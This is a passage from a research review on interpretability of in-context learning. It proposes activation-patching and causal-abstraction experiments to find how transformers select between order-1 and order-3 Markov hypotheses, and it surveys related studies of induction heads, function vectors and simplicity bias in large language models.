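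In Pythia, heads that lost the pattern came to attend mostly to the first token, and removing them no longer did any harm. A head that loses the pattern may therefore have left the circuit or taken on a different role in it. The evidence for a change of role comes from a single training run of one model. Overall accuracy on the copying test was also only 4–5%, so Xu had to compare each result with several random controls.

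The attention pattern could be even less helpful for identifying a selector. A head that adds up scores from the whole prompt should attend almost evenly to every position. It would then look like a head with no particular function, so all 36 heads need testing.

### A pair of prompts that differ only in the evidence

The design below combines these methods and does not come from a published experiment. It needs two prompts that end in the same three symbols and support the same bigram and tetragram predictions, but contain different evidence about the order.

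One experiment starts with a 300-symbol prompt that ends in abc and comes from an order-3 chain. The experimenter then shuffles the prompt, preserving the first symbol and how often each symbol follows each other symbol. Any order-1 chain gives both prompts exactly the same probability, so their order-1 scores are identical. The shuffle destroys the dependence on older symbols, and with it the evidence for order 3.

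The experimenter can generate many such shuffles and keep one that also ends in abc, has the same next-token counts after abc as the original prompt, and matches its counts after bc as closely as possible. For example, if a followed c in 50 of 100 cases and followed abc in 8 of 11 in both prompts, the Bayesian prediction for a is 51/103, or 0.50, under order 1 and 9/14, or 0.64, under order 3. If the evidence about the order is strong, the ideal predictor outputs about 0.64 on the original prompt and 0.50 on the shuffled one, and the difference comes only from the weights it gives the two orders.

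The network's outputs on this pair are informative even before any patching. If a network used only the counts for the current context, the evidence would be almost evenly balanced, and it would output about 0.58 on both prompts. The odds would be about 1.3 to 1 in favour of separate probabilities, counting only whether the next symbol was a and treating all other contexts ending in c as one group. A network that chose the order from symbol frequencies would also treat both prompts the same way, since shuffling leaves the frequencies unchanged. If the outputs don't differ over a few hundred such pairs, the network has no selector that uses the whole prompt, at least for prompts like these.

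### Patching the switch

If the outputs differ, the next step is to run the original prompt again, but with one component's output at the last position replaced by its output on the shuffled prompt. A change from 0.64 to 0.50 is a complete switch, and a change to 0.57 is half of one. The experiment covers all 42 components in this direction, and then in the opposite direction, with each component's output on the original prompt inserted into the shuffled run.

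If the switch is complete, the component could hold either the weights of the two orders or the finished prediction, which is also 0.50 on the shuffled prompt. Using an unrelated order-1 prompt as the donor would distinguish the two. This prompt would also end in abc, but the token a would follow c in 20 of 100 cases and abc in 4 of 11, so the prompt's own predictions would be 0.20 from c and 0.36 from abc.

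| Probability of a after the patch | What the component would have carried |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | Nothing that affects this prediction |
| 0.50 | Evidence about the order, or the weights |
| 0.36 | The donor's tetragram counts |
| 0.20 | The donor's finished prediction |

Partial effects can also produce these values, so the experiment needs many donors with different counts. Regressing the patched output on the donors' and recipients' statistics would show which statistics the output depends on. Patching a component that carries the donor's bigram counts into an order-3 prompt would leave the output at 0.64, because the network gives those counts almost no weight there. Patching the same component into an order-1 prompt would reveal its effect.

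Patching only the last position could miss the components that compute the scores. If each position holds the score of one prediction, replacing one of 300 scores would have little effect. The researcher would have to replace the scoring component's output at every position with its output on the shuffled prompt, without changing the components that collect the current statistics.

Strong evidence can also hide a component's effect. Suppose six heads contribute equally to the log odds, which are 30 in favour of order 3 on the original prompt and 30 in favour of order 1 on the shuffled one. Patching one head lowers the log odds on the original prompt from 30 to 20, which barely changes the output. If the log odds are only 3 in each direction, the same patch raises the weight on order 1 from 5% to 12%. The test set should therefore include shorter prompts with weaker evidence.

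The network that Deora and colleagues trained only on order-3 chains is the natural control. It should output about 0.64 on both matched prompts, and swapping its components' outputs between the prompts should change little. The two networks were trained separately, so their heads don't correspond one to one, but the largest change in the control's output shows how much patching alone can alter a prediction.

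A disentangled transformer trained on the same mixture would make the patches easier to interpret, because every head's output stays separate. But it has no MLPs, so it might not learn this selection. A circuit found there would only be a hypothesis about the standard network, and we would need to test it there with the same patches.

### What each candidate predicts

The matched prompts give the rival accounts different results to predict.

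| Candidate | Predicted result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit selector | Patching one or a few components moves the output to the recipient's own bigram prediction | No small group does this without also importing the donor's prediction |
| Soft blending with a fixed scale | Nearly the same output on both matched prompts | Clearly different outputs |
| Soft blending with a scale that depends on the prompt | Patched evidence changes how widely the matching head spreads its attention | The output still switches when attention patterns stay fixed |
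| Distributed belief | Many components each shift the log odds slightly, and the shifts add up | One component accounts for nearly the whole switch |

One could test the third row by patching the evidence into the original prompt while holding all later attention weights at their unpatched values. If the output still moves to 0.50, the network combines the two statistics after the heads have collected them, probably in an MLP. If it stays at 0.64, the switch works through attention. The first and third rows could both be right, because a circuit that scores the orders could use its result to set the scale of a matching head.

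When many components each have a small effect, the belief may be distributed across them, or several heads might each hold a complete copy, like the redundant induction heads that Singh and colleagues found. An experiment could distinguish these cases by replacing the outputs of all but one of these heads with their averages over a mixed set of prompts. The remaining head could still switch the output correctly if it held a complete copy, but would shift the log odds by only a fraction of the usual amount if it held a part.

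### Finding a variable instead of a component

A distributed belief may lie along a direction in the residual stream that no single head writes. A linear probe can find a candidate direction, and shifting the activations along it can test whether the network uses it, as Mohammadpour and Franke did for a hidden cause. For Markov order, the test should cover several final contexts, because a direction that only made one token more likely would raise that token's probability in every context instead of moving each prediction to the bigram statistic for its context.

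Causal abstraction makes this kind of test systematic. The researcher first writes down an algorithm, here one that computes the weight on order 1 from the prompt and then mixes the two statistics. An alignment, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines it, assigns each of the algorithm's variables a set of network variables and a function that translates their values. The researcher then swaps the weight between two prompts in the algorithm, makes the matching swap in the network, and compares the outputs. The algorithm describes the network if the two agree under such changes, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls having "the same counterfactual behavior".

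Because a variable need not coincide with individual neurons, researchers usually learn an invertible map φ that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. For a recipient activation h_r and a donor activation h_d, the swap is

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_r)\ \text{with the chosen coordinates taken from}\ \phi(h_d)\big).$$

Distributed alignment search adjusts φ, usually a rotation, until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

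If φ can be any function, the test becomes trivial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network can then be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can recover the whole prompt from the activation, compute the order itself, and produce a new activation that gives the desired output, so the selection happens in the map rather than the network. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% agreement on language models with random weights when the task was to decide which of two names completes a sentence.

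Restricting φ to linear maps blocks this proof but not every false result. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 on the original prompt and 1 on the shuffled one, but no later component uses it. The second controls whether the network uses bigram statistics, and it is 0 on both prompts. Swapping the whole activation would leave the output unchanged. Swapping only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which changes the second coordinate and switches the output. The experiment would seem to show an order variable that the network doesn't have. The paper reports such features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

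Geiger and colleagues accept that looser constraints on the map can produce too many claims about what a system represents, and argue for judging such claims by how well they generalise and predict. Here that would mean fitting φ on some prompts, then predicting the effect of swaps in prompts with other lengths, other endings and more balanced evidence. This should expose a map that works only for the pairs it was fitted to, but might not detect a parasite feature, whose two directions could work just as well on new prompts.

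Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest explanation among those that are faithful enough to the network. If the explanation's length included the map φ, a φ that computed the order itself would make the explanation long. But a parasite feature needs only one extra direction, so a length penalty wouldn't rule it out either. A network and an algorithm can also match under intervention without this showing where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

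The control network allows a more direct check because it never predicts with bigram statistics, so it has no order variable that could switch them on. If the same search finds one there, the search has created it. A variable in the main network is credible only if its swaps match the algorithm much better than the best swaps in the control do, and if patching whole components, without a learned map, also changes the output.

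### Dating the parts during training

To find out how gradient descent builds the selector, a researcher can repeat the tests on saved copies of the network (checkpoints) from different stages of training. The statistics, the scores and the switch need separate dates:

- **Statistics:** the first checkpoint at which patching some component makes the output follow the donor's tetragram counts. The same test on order-1 prompts dates the bigram counts.
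- **Switch:** the first checkpoint at which the output is closer to bigram statistics on ordinary order-1 prompts and closer to tetragram statistics on order-3 prompts.
- **Scores:** the first checkpoint at which a probe can separate the matched prompts by their log odds and the control network's activations don't allow the same.

It is hardest to tell when the scores form, because they don't affect the output until another part of the network uses them. One can attach the later layers of a fully trained network to an early checkpoint and test whether they can already use its scores. Both should come from the same training run, because networks with different random initializations carry the same information in different directions of the residual stream. When Singh and colleagues fixed a network's first layer at fully trained weights, the rest learned much faster if those weights came from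 a run with the same initialization.

| Order of appearance | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Statistics, scores, switch | The scores began as a by-product of counting, and the switch later made use of them |
| Statistics, switch, scores | A crude clue such as symbol frequencies started the switch, and better evidence replaced it |
| Statistics, then scores and switch together | The scores and the switch were of little use without each other |
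| Bigram statistics, then tetragram statistics and switch together | The tetragram rule paid off only once the network could restrict it to order-3 prompts |

These dates are only correlational evidence. A part that appears just before the loss drops may not have caused the drop, and a part that appears suddenly might have developed smoothly if the others had already been in place. Singh and colleagues show this with a model that learns three quantities, a, b and c, whose product should reach a target. If each is a single number and the target is 1, the gradient pushes a upwards at a rate of bc(1 − abc). With a at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01 if b and c are also at 0.1, and 0.9 if they are already at 1. Checkpoints from ordinary training therefore show a staying nearly flat and then jumping, although it would rise smoothly if b and c were already at 1.

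Their remedy is to clamp part of a circuit, holding it at its ideal behaviour from the first training step, and watch how the rest develops. When they clamped the first-layer head's attention to the previous token, the loss fell much as before. Clamping everything the first layer does shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they clamped the whole matching operation, the network learned to copy the label smoothly, without a plateau. They concluded that three parts interact to produce the sudden drop: the first layer's copying, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output.

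Clamping also showed that adding image classes delayed the matching, while adding labels delayed the copying to the output. However, the method requires a good idea of the circuit beforehand, and clamping a part to its ideal behavior can make the remaining task easier than it is in ordinary training. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads had been helping with the copying.

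For the mixture of orders 1 and 3, one clamp could add the exact log odds to the residual stream at every position, in a fixed direction, and another could supply the smoothed bigram and tetragram predictions. The network would then only have to learn to switch between the predictions. If it still went through a plateau, the switch itself would probably consist of several interacting parts.

The log-odds clamp would also help explain why networks have trouble learning the tetragram rule when 90% of the training sequences are order-1. If the trouble comes from having to learn the rule while also learning when to apply it, supplying the log odds should remove most of the delay. If the delay remains, the more likely cause is that the network sees too few order-3 sequences to learn the rule quickly.

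## Do the findings hold in large language models?

Deora and colleagues also tested one pretrained language model, GPT-4, on prompts in which each example was a string of five, six or seven bits followed by a one-bit label. A simple rule sets the label to the first bit, while a complex rule sets it to the majority value of three bits whose positions change from prompt to prompt, such as the second, fourth and fifth.

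In the ambiguous prompts, the first-bit rule and the majority rule both gave the correct label for every example. For instance, 10011 has the label 1 under either rule. Each prompt ended with a string on which the rules disagree, such as 10001, where the first bit is 1 and the majority is 0. In the other prompts, the labels followed the majority and differed from the first bit. Each setting had 50 prompts. GPT-4's answers matched the first bit after ambiguous examples and agreed more with the majority after the others.

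The result fits a preference for simple rules, but the first bit is also the most prominent, and GPT-4 may favour whatever comes first. Language models do have such preferences. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-3 favours increasing functions and that examples in the prompt can shift this bias.

The other prompts have a problem too, because GPT-4 could have given the majority's answer without computing a majority. If every label differs from the first bit, the rule "give the opposite of the first bit" fits all the examples and gives the same answer as the majority on the final string.

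It also isn't obvious how an ideal predictor would answer the ambiguous prompts, because its answer depends on the number of bits. Suppose it gives equal prior weight to copying one bit and to taking a majority of three, and treats all rules of each type as equally likely. With five bits, there are 5 copying rules and 10 majority rules. Enough ambiguous examples rule out all but one copying rule and four majority rules: the intended one, and three that combine the first bit with two of the intended bits. The marginal likelihoods are then 1/5 for copying and 4/10 for majority, so copying has a posterior probability of 1/3. With seven bits, it would be 0.56.

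Even the five-bit predictor would match the first bit on three quarters of the final strings, because two of the four majority rules also match it on those strings. Answers that match the first bit therefore don't show that GPT-4 was using the copying rule. The rules also aren't nested, because copying one bit is not a special case of taking a majority of three different bits.

### Newer models

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, on a different task. The models included GPT-5.4 and o3. Each problem describes an invented world of categories, members and properties, with some facts left out, and the model must write hypotheses that explain a set of observations. For example, if the missing fact were that all rodents are mammals, a model could also explain the observations with two separate hypotheses, that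 rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals.

Their quality score is higher when each hypothesis explains more. It is the average number of times the proposed hypotheses are used to explain the observations, divided by the same average for the simplest set of hypotheses. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times. A model that proposes five hypotheses, used ten times in total, has an average of two, so its score is two divided by three, or 0.67.

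All seven models tested scored above 80% when the categories had only one level and one fact was missing. Accuracy dropped sharply with more levels and more missing facts. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B and could explain nearly all the observations in worlds with fewer levels, but they found the simplest explanation notably less often. In worlds with more levels, it helped to give the models solved examples with the same number of levels.

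This is evidence against a general preference for the simplest explanation, but it doesn't directly contradict the Markov results. A model that lists rats and squirrels separately may have failed to find the shorter explanation, but its predictions about a new rodent might still be right. The toy networks only had to predict, and they had trained on both hypothesis classes many times.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) came closer to the Markov test by measuring how often pretrained forecasting models gave a simple continuation of a series a higher probability than a complex one. The large version of one model, Chronos, gave the simple continuation a higher probability more consistently than smaller versions did. However, these are not language models, and they might give simple continuations a higher probability regardless of the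 earlier part of the series.

### Which heads matter for in-context learning

There is more evidence about the components that language models use to learn from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Researchers obtain it by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for that task. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

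To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with correct examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by this measure didn't overlap with the top 2% of induction heads. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and most function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads.

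This correlation affects the results of ablations. Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they spared induction heads that were also among the top function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell only about as much as it did for random heads. Ablating function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. In the smallest model, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating function vector heads.

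This seems to conflict with the ablations described at the start, where removing the induction heads reduced two language models to chance on synthetic sequences. The tasks could explain the difference. On a synthetic sequence, a model has to copy patterns from the prompt, while for antonyms it only has to recognise a task it already learned in pretraining. Markov prompts are more like the synthetic sequences, so induction heads could matter more for them than these 19 tasks suggest.

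The results also depend on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues used the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this drop more than ablating function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. Olsson and colleagues noticed that ablating most other heads seemed to improve this measure, but the drop can grow even when a model gets worse at both positions. For example, if an ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.6 at the 50th token and from 2.5 to 2.8 at the 500th, the drop grows from 0.5 to 0.8.

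A function vector resembles a belief about which task the prompt contains. The experiments identify heads that carry information about the task once the examples have made it clear, but they don't test how a model chooses between a simple and a complex task that fit the same examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. The researchers found that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, possibly in the same head. This is a conjecture based on timing, and they propose testing it by removing induction heads during training.

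### N-gram rules without a selector

Language models also seem to vary how much context they use. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared the predictions of a 160-million-parameter model with rules based on word counts. The counts came from the model's training data, a collection of children's stories, not from the prompt. To predict the word after "the tired dog", one rule uses all three words, another ignores "tired", and a third averages over all the words that could replace "tired".

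For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely next token. The rules in the table use up to seven tokens of context.

| Rule used for each prediction | Same top token as the model |
|---|---|
| Longest recent context that occurs in the training data | 56.7% |
| Closest rule that uses only the most recent tokens | 65.6% |
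| Closest rule that can also skip tokens | 71.1% |
| Closest rule that can also average over tokens | 78.0% |

With another way of measuring closeness, the last figure was 79%. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, agreement was 68%.

Nguyen distinguishes the form of a prediction from how the model selects it. A prediction may take the form of a simple rule even if nobody knows how the model arrives at that rule and not another. In this experiment, Nguyen selects the rule after seeing the model's prediction, by searching up to 378 rules for the best match. A large set of rules will produce some matches by luck.

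Only the first row fixes the choice of rule in advance, and its agreement is much lower. To measure how much of the difference is due to hindsight, one could train a separate program to choose a rule from the context alone, then test it on new stories. If it matched the model nearly as often as the best rule does, the choice would be predictable. Finding the components that make the choice would still require interventions.

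During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to those of the short rules. Later they moved away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context but kept moving closer to rules that use six or seven. The toy networks also learned short contexts before long ones. But the model's shift is a change in what its weights store about children's stories, not a choice between hypotheses for a new source.

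### A readable measure of uncertainty

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looks for signs of Bayesian inference inside pretrained models. It is the third paper in the series that began with *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. In its main task, a prompt labels up to eight words as positive or negative and ends with an unlabeled word. The ideal predictor starts with a uniform prior on the share of positive words and assumes that one label in ten is wrong.

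In Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-410M, the position of last-layer vectors along the direction in which they varied most correlated with the ideal predictor's uncertainty, at about 0.65 to 0.80. The correlation was only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention compresses keys and values.

The models' uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.23 to 0.59 bits. This gap is large if the ideal is the entropy of the next label. Under the assumptions above, that entropy starts at 1 bit and is still about 0.70 bits after eight identical labels, so a model that always had an entropy of 1 bit would be off by at most about 0.30 bits.

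One of the controls is also hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words and found that the vectors mostly stopped moving along the direction as examples were added. They take this as a sign that the models respond to real evidence. But under the likelihood they state, only the number of positive labels matters, and shuffling doesn't change that number, so an ideal predictor would have responded the same way to the shuffled and original labels.

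In the most informative experiment, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction from Pythia-410M at five layers. The correlation between position along the direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the error relative to the ideal changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but doesn't perform it. In this case, a probe would have found a quantity that the model hardly needs for the task.

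The paper's general claims about geometry are less secure. According to its abstract, prompts from a single subject confine the vectors to fewer directions. Of the three models in the main comparison, only Llama clearly showed this. Its top two directions accounted for 51% of the variation on mixed prompts and 74% on mathematics. The corresponding figures were 61% and 64% in Phi-2, and both were nearly 100% in Pythia-410M. Elsewhere, the paper gives much lower figures for Pythia-410M on mixed prompts. None of this concerns a choice between simple and complex hypotheses, since the labelling task has a single class.

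### Why the toy results are hard to transfer

In the toy experiments, researchers chose the training mixture, so they could calculate what the network should predict. Nobody can write down the corresponding prior for a language model, because its training text contains many kinds of sequence in unknown proportions, and later training for conversation changes its predictions. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* points out that natural language has no true posterior to check a model against.

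Several hypotheses can also fit the same prompt, and experimenters don't control which ones. A string of letters from an order-1 chain could be a code, a typing exercise, part of a DNA sequence or a test of the model, and each would lead to different expectations about repetition and randomness. If a model's output differs from both bigram and tetragram statistics, the model may have made an error, or it may be giving weight to a hypothesis that the researcher didn't consider. The Boolean test had the same problem even with two short rules, because the ideal answer depended on which other rules were allowed.

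### What could still be tested

Some tests don't require knowing the model's prior. The matched prompts proposed for the toy networks differ only in their evidence about the order, so a model that ignores this evidence should give nearly the same output on both, whatever its prior. Researchers have given Qwen2.5 models sequences of coin tosses and of four symbols, so such prompts are practical. The letters would need to vary, because a language model may expect some letters to follow others.

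Bayes' rule also predicts how fast the output should change. Let p₁ and p₃ be the probabilities of some symbol under the order-1 and order-3 rules, and p the model's output. If the model mixes the two rules, its weight on order 1 is

$$w=\frac{p-p_3}{p_1-p_3}.$$

The unknown prior on the orders adds only a constant to the log odds of this weight, so it cancels when one compares two prompts. If p₁ = 0.50 and p₃ = 0.64, an output of 0.57 means equal weights. A prompt with 2 more units of log evidence for order 1 over order 3 should lower the output to about 0.52. A smaller drop would mean that the model underuses the evidence, and an output outside 0.50 to 0.64 would mean that it isn't mixing these two rules alone. The calculation still assumes a prior on the chains within each order, so one should check that the result holds for several reasonable priors.

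An easy improvement to the Boolean test would be to have the simple rule copy the fourth bit and the complex rule take the majority of the first three, which would separate simplicity from position. The prompts for the complex rule should include some examples where the majority agrees with the copied bit, so that "give the opposite of the copied bit" no longer fits. In open-weight models, researchers could then swap the outputs of function vector heads between ambiguous and unambiguous prompts. If this made the model switch rules, those heads would carry the result of the choice, and researchers could test how earlier components make it.

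The effect of the training mixture is harder to study because it requires training new models, though this is feasible at moderate size. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares language models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters across four training curricula, measuring how much each model depends on its induction heads. It does not vary the complexity of hypotheses, but a similar experiment could add order-3 sequences to the ordinary training text of all the models and order-1 sequences to that of only half. If only that half used bigram statistics on new order-1 prompts, the preference for the simpler hypothesis would depend on the added order-1 sequences, as it did in the toy networks. If both halves did, ordinary text would already be enough to teach it.
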